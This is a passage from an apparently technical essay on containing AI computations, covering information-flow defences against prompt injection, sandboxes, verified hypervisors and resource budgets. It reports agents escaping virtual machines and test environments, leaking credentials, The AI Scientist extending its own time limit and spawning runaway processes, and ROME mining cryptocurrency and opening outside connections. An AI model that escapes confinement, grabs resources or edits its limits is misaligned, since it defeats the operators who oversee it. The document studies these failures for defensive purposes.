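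The paper applies this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent program can simulate any other program, takes the state of the world as input, and has at least one harmful operation available. It concludes that containment is incomputable. The same construction works with "acts on its environment" in place of "harms people", so no procedure can correctly sort every program into those that only compute and those that also act on their environment.

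Denning and Denning had noted the same obstacle in 1977. Deciding whether a forbidden flow can ever happen would also solve the halting problem. They therefore had the compiler check whether any statement specifies a forbidden flow, including statements the program can never reach. Their example is "if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z", under a policy that forbids only flows from z to y. The program is safe because the two conditions can't both hold, but the compiler rejects it. This stricter check lets the compiler always give an answer and, within its model, never accept an insecure program.

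A checker of this kind rejects the program in the impossibility proof because the program's text contains the harmful operation, without determining whether T stops. The impossibility result applies only to a checker that must accept every safe program and reject every unsafe one.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, argues that engineers need to verify particular programs rather than every possible program, and can write those programs with verification in mind. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. The paper adds that designers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

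Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs such as train schedulers, but argue that it cannot help with superintelligence. To solve problems like epidemics, they say, a superintelligence would need a fully general programming language and data about the whole world. This objection is stronger against a general agent than against a proof search. A general programming language is not an obstacle, because Volpano and colleagues' small language can express any computation if its integers have no upper limit, and the type checker works on all its programs. The checker restricts where results can go. The impossibility proof depends on a similar restriction, since it assumes that running T cannot hurt anyone because T is isolated from the world.

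Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, is pessimistic about controlling AI in general but accepts that people can fully verify a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses. He focuses on self-improving superintelligence as the hardest case. A program that rewrites its own code would need a new check after each change, or a proof that covers all the changes in advance. For less extreme systems, the practical question is how many useful programs a conservative checker rejects.

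### Flow labels for language-model agents

Some evidence on that question comes from language model agents, which can call tools to read files, send messages or make payments. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, and the agent may follow them. This attack, called prompt injection, violates integrity because untrusted data affects a trusted action. Two systems published in 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, use flow labels to prevent it.

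CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, divides the work between two models, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted material but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels and allows or denies the call. An attacker who controls a document can change the values taken from it, but the design is meant to prevent the document from adding steps to the plan.

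*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system from Microsoft. FIDES labels messages and tool results, or single fields within them, to record whether they are trusted and who may read them. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. When a tool returns data that would taint the planning model's context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then pass the data to another tool without reading it.

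Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what a variable contains, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. The planner can query a quarantined model that must answer in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit from the untrusted email, and a policy may allow that much influence.

FIDES enforces explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. For any given sequence of steps, confidential data cannot change what the agent writes to public places. But the choice of steps may depend on confidential data, so an observer who sees which tools the agent calls can learn something about that data. Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference as too restrictive because it would in effect forbid any publicly visible tool call after the agent had read confidential data. Their model also excludes timing and the length of network packets.

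They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. Using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, they compared FIDES with a basic agent that shows all tool results to the model. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed without attacks.

| Setting | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent, policies | FIDES, no policies | FIDES, policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
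| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 |

Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies, none succeeded against either, once the researchers had excluded cases that the benchmark misjudged or the policies permitted. The policies provided the security but made the agents less useful. Hidden variables recovered some of that usefulness. With policies on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent on average, and 16 points more when both used o1, a stronger model. Part of the remaining gap comes from the tasks rather than from weak models, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent.

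Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), it stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran it with policies on and off. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. With them off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. ELBA, the agent in *Language-Based Agent Control*, completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL in the Slack setting with policies on, and about 15% more with them off. Whether CaMeL's task performance is comparable therefore seems to depend heavily on which policies are in force.

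The reruns also revealed a weakness in the separation between plan and data. In a task that required following a file's instructions precisely, the planner wrote a program that carried out whatever instructions the file contained. With policies off, an attacker who controlled the file could control the agent. The planner had in effect written an interpreter for arbitrary instructions, the kind of design CSER suggested avoiding.

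Systems from 2026 mostly try to recover usefulness or cover new settings. *APPA* (2026) helps an agent find a permitted way to continue after a policy blocks it. On another benchmark, none of 720 attacks on the agent succeeded, and it completed 64% to 77% of tasks. Comparison agents with open policies completed 90% to 92.5%, but 30% to 39.5% of attacks on them succeeded. *SPA* (2026) extends flow control to agents that persist between requests. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) presents multi-CaMeL, which covers groups of agents. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), multi-CaMeL sends trusted instructions and data from tools through separate channels. CaMeLoT adds checks before the plan runs, which brings it closer to Denning and Denning's proposal.

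Some failures may be impossible for any such system to prevent. If a user asks an agent to make whatever payment a document specifies, and an attacker wrote the document, then paying the attacker follows the user's instructions. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that four independent systems left much the same few cases unsolved, and treats these cases as a limit of information-flow defences in general.

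### The program around the model

These guarantees concern the program around a language model. FIDES gives each response from its planning model the combined label of everything the model was shown, because nobody can trace precisely which parts affected the response. It also assumes that the model is trustworthy and that attackers control only the data. If the model wrote a plan for its own reasons, FIDES would still treat the plan as trusted as long as the model had read only trusted material.

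In one FIDES test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner could not see the transactions' subject lines because FIDES had hidden them as untrusted. It judged one transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password. The policy allowed this because the label showed that no untrusted text had influenced the choice. The label and policy did not cover whether a large amount was a good reason to change the password.

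The same limit applies to the code that runs a trained model. This code mostly multiplies the input by large tables of numbers, called weights, and it stays the same when the weights change. A type checker could in principle prove that the code writes only to its output variable whatever the weights are, even if an adversary trained them. Such a proof therefore shows nothing about what a particular model has learned, including how it chooses among valid answers.

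## Sandboxes and verified isolation

A sandbox is a restricted setting in which a program runs with limited access to files, networks and devices. It checks the program's requests as the program runs, so unlike a type checker, it does not need the source code. It can therefore hold a program whose owner keeps the code secret, or one that a language model has just written.

### One request, layer by layer

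The processor lets a running program calculate and use the memory the operating system has assigned to it. For anything else, such as opening a file, the program makes a system call. It puts the details of the request in an agreed place and executes an instruction that hands control of the processor to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel then carries out the request or returns an error. Sandboxes add checks along this path.

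Suppose the proof search runs in a virtual machine on the rented server and tries to send a message to another computer. To do this it must make a system call, which a filter checks against a list of permitted calls before the kernel acts on it. The usual filter on Linux is seccomp. Its strictest mode permits only four calls, which let a program read from files that are already open, write to them, return from a signal handler, and exit. In principle, a search that reads its theorem from one open file and writes its proof to another could run in this mode, and seccomp would kill it if it tried to open a network connection. Most programs need more calls than these. The filter reduces the amount of kernel code that the program can reach, but the operator still has to trust the kernel because the kernel enforces the filter.

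If the call gets past the filter, the kernel applies the limits attached to the process (the running copy of the program), including those of the user account it runs under. Linux can also give a process its own restricted view of the system's files, processes and network devices. A search with no network device in its view has nothing to send a message through. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes similar kernel-enforced limits for Claude Code, a programming agent that runs on users' own computers. The agent may read files and may write inside its workspace, but by default it has no network access. But the kernel itself can have flaws. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, point to Copy Fail, which let programs gain extra privileges and was in the Linux kernel for nearly a decade before anyone disclosed it.

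Inside a virtual machine, the kernel that has handled the call so far is a guest. Its network card is simulated, and when it tries to use the card, control passes to the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and divides the real hardware among them. If the search has taken over the guest kernel, the filter and the process limits no longer hold, but the hypervisor still separates the search from the server. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, uses six main isolation mechanisms, and Anthropic says two of them would survive such a takeover because they are outside the guest kernel. The trusted base now contains the hypervisor, the software that simulates devices, and the processor's support for virtualization, but no longer the guest kernel.

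Finally, a proxy, a program that relays network traffic, checks the message's destination against a list of permitted addresses. The operator has to trust the proxy and also everything that the services at those addresses will do for anyone who contacts them. Anthropic learned from an outside report that hidden instructions in a file had led Cowork to send a user's documents to Anthropic's own address, and that the documents had ended up in an attacker's account. The proxy had checked the destination correctly, since the address was on the list. Anthropic now treats each entry on such a list as permission to use every function at that address.

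Rules spread over several layers can be hard to understand in combination. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) describes encoding the permission policy of OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, as logical formulas so that an automatic solver can check containment properties. The proof covers the policy as written, and the kernel, hypervisor and proxy still have to enforce that policy.

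### Proofs about kernels and hypervisors

*seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (Murray et al., 2013) proves a form of intransitive noninterference for the seL4 kernel. The domains are partitions of the system, and the operator decides which partitions may send information to which others. The proof covers the 8,830 lines of C that implement the kernel, so it rules out leaks caused by programming mistakes in that code as well as leaks caused by the design.

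The kernel must be configured so that partitions take turns on a fixed schedule, because otherwise a busy partition could change when another one runs. Programs must check their devices at intervals instead of receiving interrupts. The proof assumes that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware are correct, and it does not cover timing channels.

Such proofs take a lot of work. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (2021), Li, Li and colleagues put the verification of seL4 at ten person-years for about 9,000 lines, without separating the information-flow proof from the rest. Their own target was KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. KVM and the parts of Linux it depends on have more than two million lines, which would take over two thousand person-years to verify at seL4's rate.

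Li and colleagues avoided this by moving everything that protects virtual machines from each other into a core of 3,800 lines. The core runs at a higher privilege level than the rest of the hypervisor, including the host's Linux kernel, and controls all access to the virtual machines' memory. They assumed that an attacker might control the rest of the hypervisor. The resulting system, SeKVM, keeps KVM's features and runs real workloads only modestly slower. The proof, which took two person-years, shows that other virtual machines and the untrusted part of the hypervisor cannot learn a virtual machine's private data or tamper with it.

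Some information has to get out, as in the policy with a gate. For example, a virtual machine may send encrypted data through a device that the untrusted part manages. The proof replaces the encrypted data with an arbitrary number that depends only on the reader's state. Any remaining influence would then be unintended, so the proof must show that there is none.

SeKVM's proof also had to account for leaks introduced during refinement, the step-by-step development of a specification into code. Suppose the hypervisor gives virtual machine A a new page of memory. A faulty version first points A's memory table at a page that belongs to B, then corrects the entry a moment later. The final table is correct, so the faulty version passes a proof that compares only the states before and after the update. But A may be running on a second processor at the same time, and can read B's page before the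 correction. The proof therefore tracks every intermediate change visible to another processor.

Li and colleagues found bugs, most of them during the noninterference proof. In these cases, the code matched its specification, but the specification itself was insecure.

SeKVM's proof does not cover side-channel attacks. It assumes that the compiler, the proof checker and the hardware model are correct, that the system starts in a good state with safe storage for its keys, and that virtual machines do not reveal their own private data, on purpose or by accident. The last assumption is reasonable for a customer who wants protection from the hosting company, but Lampson's problem is about a program that reveals data on purpose. If the proof search ran on SeKVM, the theorem would guarantee that the search could not read or alter another customer's private memory, but would not stop it from sending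 its own data through any device it could use.

### A model that may return any action

An AI agent usually acts through a framework, an ordinary program that takes the model's output and carries out the actions it requests. Moon and Varshney verify the framework and assume nothing about the model. Their proof treats the model as what verification researchers call a havoc oracle, a procedure without a body that may return any value of a fixed type called Action. The proof therefore covers every sequence of actions the model could return, even if the model is deceptive or very capable.

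At each step, the framework is in a state s and receives an action a. It emits an event e, such as reading a file, and moves to a new state s′. If it refuses the action, e has no effect. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on the step, for instance that any file the framework reads is inside a certain folder.

The proof compares two machines of this kind. M is an abstract specification of safe behaviour, with policy Π_M, and I is a detailed model of the framework, with policy Π_I. I refines M if there are a relation R between their states and a relation Q between their events such that:

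1. R relates the two starting states.
2. Whenever R relates the current states and I takes a step, M can take a step with the same action so that Q relates the two events and R relates the two new states.
3. If M's step satisfies Π_M, the matching step of I satisfies Π_I.

By the soundness theorem, if M satisfies Π_M at every step for every possible sequence of actions, and I refines M, then every step of I satisfies Π_I, no matter what chooses the actions.

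The proof starts with an arbitrary run of I. Because the starting states match, we can use the second condition to build, step by step, a run of M with the same actions. Every step of that run is safe because M is safe for all sequences. The third condition then implies that each corresponding step of I is safe.

The theorem concerns single steps, so it is weaker than noninterference in one respect. Suppose the policy lets the proof search read ten library files. All of the roughly 3.6 million orders of reading them satisfy the policy, so anyone who can see the reads could learn nearly 22 bits from the order alone.

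### Four actions and an empty record

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. They verified its central loop for an interface with four kinds of action. The policy lets an agent read only inside a configured folder, use only tools on an approved list, and take steps only up to a fixed limit. The proof is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and the Dafny compiler turns the verified program into the Python that runs. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the compiled program recorded only permitted events.

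Language models wrote the specifications and proofs. In four runs on two agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to support its answers, Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the agent's program. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. This is far less work than seL4 or SeKVM took, but the verified loop is also much simpler, and larger frameworks may have dozens of action types.

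A model that writes its own specification might describe whatever the code already does, which would prove nothing useful. Moon and Varshney therefore have the model write the safety property without seeing the implementation. It gets only the framework's interface and a template. Three automatic checks follow:

- The specification must be valid Dafny.
- Verification must fail when the pipeline removes the substance of the proof's main invariant, a condition that has to hold after every step.
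- Verification must also fail when a model inserts a plausible error into the proof.

They also ran the process with the implementation visible to measure the effect of hiding it. For the file-reading agent, the template fitted and the two versions differed little. For the document agent, the template had no fields for some of the agent's actions. The model that could not see the code used an existing field as a stand-in, while the model that could see it identified the mismatch and left the field empty, so the corresponding safety rule was true only because it had nothing to apply to.

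That specification passed all three checks and Dafny verified it, although the safety rule applied to nothing. The checks had tested a different part of the proof, which covers how the loop moves from state to state. Moon and Varshney conclude that the process also needs to check that each safety rule can apply to something. A certificate that reports only a successful verification would leave out the most important fact here, that the rule applied to nothing, so somebody has to read what the theorem proves about the agent.

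### Effect exclusivity

The theorem covers events in the framework's model. To apply it to the real world, Moon and Varshney assume effect exclusivity, which for them also means that every external effect appears in the model as an event. An agent that could call Python directly, open a file without going through the framework, or exploit a kernel flaw would violate this assumption. The model also omits concurrency, timing, side channels and hardware behaviour. The trusted base includes the policy, the relations R and Q, Dafny and its compiler, and the short piece of code that converts the AI model's raw output into an Action.

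The guarantee's value depends on the interface. A list of four narrow actions supports a strong policy. If one of the actions is "run this command", the agent can do nearly anything through it, so proving which actions occur establishes little about their effects. The proof search could in principle need only one action, which returns its answer. The policy could then tightly restrict the answer's form but not its effect on a reader, because the method excludes properties that depend on the output's meaning, such as truthfulness and manipulation.

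Moon and Varshney say production sandboxes offer only empirical guarantees, because engineers audit them instead of proving them correct. They still recommend putting one underneath the verified framework to deal with bugs and bypasses. The two methods are less independent than their ranking suggests, because if the agent can run its own code, effect exclusivity is true only while the sandbox contains that code. The universal guarantee then depends on the empirical one. A verified kernel or hypervisor would strengthen the sandbox, within the limits of its own proof.

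### Separate processors for the supervisor

An ordinary hypervisor runs on the same processors as the programs it confines, and it leaves traces of its work in shared hardware such as memory caches. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a design for dangerous AI models in which some processor cores run only the model and others run only the hypervisor. Each group of cores has its own memory and caches, and no wires connect the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory. This physical separation removes many side channels, including ones through which a model might study its own confinement.

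The access is deliberately one-sided. A hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and change its memory and registers, run it one instruction at a time, wipe the traces of its past activity, or cut its power. It can also lock the model's memory so the model cannot add or rewrite executable code. Mickens and colleagues intend the lock to stop a model from improving itself while it runs.

To use a disk, a network or a graphics processor, the model writes a request into a small region of memory that it shares with the hypervisor, and sends an interrupt. A hypervisor core examines the request, operates the device itself and puts the result in the same region. The hardware limits the rate of interrupts so that the model cannot overwhelm the hypervisor. The hypervisor grants access through capabilities called ports, each for one particular device. The model therefore has no direct path to any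 device, so the hardware comes close to enforcing effect exclusivity.

Guillotine has six levels of isolation. The first lets the model use its ports under the normal rules. The second restricts inputs or outputs, or adds logging. The third closes every port but leaves the model's cores on for inspection. The design also includes physical measures such as disconnecting network cables or flooding the data centre. The hypervisor identifies itself as a Guillotine system when it connects to another machine, and it refuses connections from other Guillotine systems so that confined models cannot work together.

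The trusted base includes the special hardware, the physical safeguards and the hypervisor's software, which Mickens and colleagues say developers should formally verify. Before loading a model, a control terminal would use attestation to check that the hardware and software are genuine. Separate cores make the hypervisor simpler, and so easier to verify, because it no longer has to share processors among programs. But a useful model needs open ports, and it can control the content and timing of the requests it sends through them.

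### The 2026 dispute

*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes how AI agents at OpenAI left a supposedly isolated test environment in 2026 and broke into another company's systems, and how Anthropic discovered similar incidents of its own. Security specialists disagreed about what to conclude from these incidents.

Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* was the most pessimistic, arguing that attempts at control are futile and that policy should turn to defence. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, saw the hack mainly as a failure of containment and argued that three-decade-old security fundamentals still determine the outcome.

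Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, describes a failure in the OpenAI case that no isolation mechanism could have fixed. An internal team saw an agent posting on an unauthorised message board in late May but did not act for about five weeks, until the agents' traffic crashed the server they were using in early July.

The most direct test came in August, when a researcher at the security firm Trail of Bits told GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, to escape from the kind of virtual machine he normally used as a sandbox (*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, 2026). The model escaped three times. He updated the software after the first escape and rebuilt part of it from the newest source code after the second, but the model then found flaws that nobody had reported. Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes the firm's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual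 machine exposes too much code to attack, and adds that using one "won't work".

The result depends partly on the virtual machine. According to a passage a reader posted under Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), apparently from the same test, the agent also attacked Firecracker, a system built to expose as little code as possible. The agent froze the machine but did not escape, though it might have with more time.

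Anthropic had reached a more favourable view of standard tools in May. Hypervisors, system-call filters and similar widely used components had held across its products, while its own network proxy had failed. This record is compatible with the August test, because a component that holds for years in ordinary use can still fail against a determined agent. The record comes mostly from products in ordinary use, where few people were directing a model to attack the hypervisor for hours.

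Anthropic's stronger argument for sandboxing is that the alternatives are unreliable. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of the actions it asked permission for, and paid less attention as the requests accumulated. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a harmful prompt that looked like routine work, and Claude sent secret credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences that look for unusual instructions had nothing to detect, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would have stopped the leak.

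Isolation also has drawbacks. The virtual machine that confined Cowork hid it from the monitoring software on companies' computers, and administrators got event logs afterwards instead of live monitoring. The whole product also stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside.

A sandbox limits what a model can do, whereas tests of its behaviour show what it tends to do. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports results from Siren, an evaluation that offers models something useful outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, and simple measures cut this by up to 96%. These results are useful evidence about behaviour, but they are not a certificate.

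The virtual machine in the August test used KVM, the hypervisor that Li and colleagues had rebuilt as SeKVM for Arm processors. SeKVM is proven to protect the private data of other virtual machines even if an attacker controls the host's Linux kernel. But the proof does not rule out an attacker taking over that kernel, which normally has access to the server's network connection. An agent could therefore escape onto the network without violating the proof's guarantees.

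## Fixed resources and the incentive to get more

Isolation matters more if a program would gain something by getting out. The proof search would, because with more processors it could examine more candidate proofs in the same time. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that the same is true of advanced AI systems, whatever their design and however harmless their goals. He expects them to have a drive to acquire resources, one of several "drives" that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

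### Why almost any goal favours more computing power

Omohundro's standard example is a chess-playing robot, which needs computing power to run its algorithms. Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the robot would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro lists the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and argues that having more of them helps with almost every goal. He expects barriers to do little good, because a sufficiently intelligent system will treat a barrier as another problem to solve if getting past it serves the system's goal.

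Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a thought experiment that is closer to the proof search. He speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search through proofs more efficiently. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) cites this speculation and expresses the reasoning behind it in a small mathematical model.

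In the model, the universe consists of n regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and the resources it assigns to a region determine which actions are available there. The agent's score is

U = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

where sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent picks whichever feasible plan gives the highest score. It is indifferent to a region if that region's term is the same whatever happens there.

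Suppose that region i is another customer's memory, that the proof search's utility does not depend on what happens there, and that the current plan leaves it alone. Suppose also that some series of actions in region i would eventually return the resources it used, as solar panels return the energy used to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a "cheap lunch". If it needs only resources that the plan left idle, adding it changes nothing in the other regions, and Uᵢ stays the same by assumption. The new plan therefore scores the same as the old one but leaves the agent with more resources, which can add options without removing any. If the best possible plan needs those resources, the agent will take them.

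Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The model is more useful for assessing objections. Its agent trades only as long as trading brings in more than taking, which counts against some critics' argument that intelligent systems will behave ethically because trade and cooperation also help with almost any goal. The agent also has no reason to leave a region alone unless its score depends on the state of that region, which counts against the argument that a powerful agent would leave people alone because resources are so abundant.

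The model assumes that the agent compares every feasible plan for the whole universe. A program that compares only steps in a proof never evaluates a plan that involves another customer's memory. People long disputed whether very capable AI could work like that.

### The dispute over tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky (2012) complained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents. Both use data to calculate which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool displays it, along with its likely consequences, for a person to use or ignore. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, and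 it has no incentive to trick the driver.

Some critics told Karnofsky that even a tool would need to collect data, which could lead it to take dangerous actions. He answered that a tool takes its data as fixed. If more data would help, it can report what to collect and why. A tool that ran short of memory could presumably report that too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute. According to the summary in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, he argued that tool AI is not trivial to build and is not obviously how people should or will develop general AI. Part of the difficulty is searching the possible actions. Karnofsky had sketched a program that scores every one, but even a route planner has too many routes for that, so it has to take shortcuts, which affect its answer. For harder problems, finding the shortcuts is a research project. Mathematicians and programmers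 needed about 30 years to establish that 20 moves are enough to solve a Rubik's Cube from any position, and they had to write new kinds of software to do it. Yudkowsky concluded that a planner able to improve on such results would have to do original computer science and write its own code, which would make it much less like Google Maps. He also denied that most software only makes suggestions, since a computer reallocates its memory without anyone's approval.

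A different objection, which Gwern makes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, is that tools may be possible but will lose to agents. Gwern's economic reason is that people are slow. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, improving the software can at most double its speed. The technical reason is that choosing actions improves thinking as well as acting. A neural network gives better answers if it can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and when to consult an outside database. An agent can also choose to do nothing, so with enough experience to learn when acting is useless, it should do at least as well as a tool. Gwern accepts that agents are harder to build and can take far more computation to train.

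The economic prediction has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, notes that AI companies now deliberately make their systems more agentic because users want that. It also argues that training systems to be effective makes them behave more like agents, whether or not anyone intends it.

Much of Gwern's list, though, poses no problem for a certificate. A network that decides how long to compute on each part of a problem still uses only its assigned memory and processors, while one that consults an outside database goes beyond them.

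### Dividing a budget and enlarging it

Gwern describes networks that use more computation on the hard parts of a problem, within a given limit. If developers train such a network only to reduce its errors, it will use as much time as possible on every problem, which is a mild form of the incentive to get more resources. Developers therefore penalize each extra round of computation, and the network learns to stop once its answer is good enough.

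A proof search can manage its budget in a similar way. If it has a million steps and ten promising lemmas, it can give most of the steps to the lemmas where it is making progress without changing the total. It would enlarge its budget if, for instance, it raised the limit or ran part of the work on somebody else's machine.

The same planning can lead software to make good use of the computing resources it has or to acquire more. Gwern quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom on software that plans its own search, including how best to use the available resources. Such software might come across a plan that begins by acquiring more of them and eliminating anyone who could interrupt. Both kinds of behaviour make the software likelier to find a solution in time, so the success criterion does not distinguish between them.

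A designer can separate them by restricting which plans the search compares. *Safety Data Sheets for Optimization Processes* recommends doing this before the search starts. For example, a thermostat's designers can leave lighting a small fire in the house out of its options, so it never has to evaluate that plan and reject it as unsafe. A search whose only options are inference rules is restricted in this way, but a language model that writes and runs code as it searches can choose any program it can write, so its budget has to come from outside.

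### How to enforce a budget

The most common method is a quota. An operating system such as Linux can limit a group of processes to, say, 8 gigabytes of memory and half of one processor's time. If the group uses up its share of processor time, the kernel makes it wait. If the group needs more memory than its limit allows and the kernel cannot free any, the kernel kills one of its processes. The limit has to cover the whole group because a program could get around per-process limits by starting more processes.

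Static partitioning divides a computer's resources among programs before any of them runs. Some aircraft computers give each program its own region of memory and its own slots in a repeating schedule. A program with 20 milliseconds in every 100 gets 4.8 hours of processor time a day, and it cannot use another program's slot even when that program is idle. This wastes capacity, but anyone can work out from the schedule the most processor time a program can get, without knowing what the program does.

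Metering counts the work a program does. Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a shared ledger, runs small programs called smart contracts that strangers submit. A contract that never stopped would hold up every computer on the network, and because of the halting problem, no general check can identify all such contracts in advance. Ethereum therefore prices every instruction in units called gas, and whoever runs a contract pays for a fixed amount of gas beforehand. Ethereum deducts the price of each instruction from that amount. If too little gas is left, it stops the contract and undoes its changes, but the person who ran it still pays the fee.

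Suppose a meter of this kind deducts 5 units for each inference step and 200 for each new page of memory from the proof search's budget of 1,000,000 units. If the search takes 1,000 pages, it uses 200,000 units and has 800,000 left, enough for 160,000 steps. If it then splits into two branches, with 600,000 units for one and 200,000 for the other, the branches can take 120,000 and 40,000 steps, which still total 160,000.

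The general bound is that no program can carry out more than 200,000 operations. This is because the units used and the units left always add up to 1,000,000, the meter never lets the number left fall below zero, and every operation uses at least 5 units. The proof concerns only the meter, so like Moon and Varshney's proof about an agent's framework, it holds even if an adversary wrote the program.

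The prices still have to reflect the work each operation requires. In 2016, attackers slowed the Ethereum network with operations priced far too low for the work they caused, and the developers had to raise those prices.

Some type systems can work out a bound from the program's text before it runs. In one approach, each item of data carries units to cover the work done on it. Suppose a function checks a finished proof line by line and uses 4 units to check each line and 3 to report the verdict. If every line carries 4 units, taking a line off the list releases just enough to check it, and the remaining lines still carry enough for their own checks. The compiler turns these requirements into inequalities, solves them and reports a bound of 4n + 3 units for a proof of n lines, or 4,003 units for 1,000 lines.

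As with flow types, the compiler rejects some harmless programs, here because it cannot find a bound for them. It would have trouble with the proof search, because in any reasonably strong system of mathematics, no computable formula can use a theorem's length to set an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. The programmer can solve this by building a meter into the program, in the form of a counter that goes down at every step and stops the search at zero. The compiler can then express the bound in terms of the counter's starting value.

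### Work done somewhere else

Each of these bounds covers only work done in a particular place. Suppose the metered search can use 50 units to send a request to another computer, which runs a billion steps and sends back the result. The meter records 50 units, plus a little for reading the reply. The search has benefited from 5,000 times as many steps as the meter could ever allow, but the proof of the bound is still correct because it covers only operations that the meter counts. A cost-bound type has the same limitation because it covers only the program's own text, as does a schedule that covers only the partitioned machine.

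The search may end up running on another computer even if it cannot reach that computer over a network. If it reports that it found no proof but was close, the mathematician may rent a larger server and run it again there. Karnofsky's tool would suggest this openly, and a person would decide whether to do it.

To show that a computation acquires no resources, a certifier must bound what the computation uses inside its allotment. It must also prove effect exclusivity, or at least that no channel leads to computing power elsewhere. The bound holds only if the program cannot change the limit, which at least one research system has tried to do.

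### Two documented cases

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system of the same name that used language models to propose machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, and write up the results. It ran with very little sandboxing. When experiments exceeded the time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, retells a case in which the system changed a two-hour limit to four hours.

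In another run, the system wrote code that kept relaunching it, until the number of processes grew out of control and somebody had to step in. In a third run, it saved so many copies of a model during training that they filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

The developers report what the system did but do not claim to know why. The extra processes and the full disk look like programming mistakes, since neither obviously helped the experiment. Raising the time limit would have helped, and would have been pointless if the experiment had already had enough time, so this edit fits Ward and colleagues' description of an instrumental action. But programmers often raise a time limit when their code runs into it, and a language model trained on their code may have copied the habit without representing what the extra time was for. Distinguishing these explanations would require a test that varies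 what the edit achieves.

A more serious case involved ROME, a language model trained to carry out long programming tasks. According to its developers' paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), a firewall run by Alibaba Cloud flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. When the violations recurred, they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the model was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed it starting the actions that caused the violations. In one instance it opened a remote-access connection to an outside address. It also used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency.

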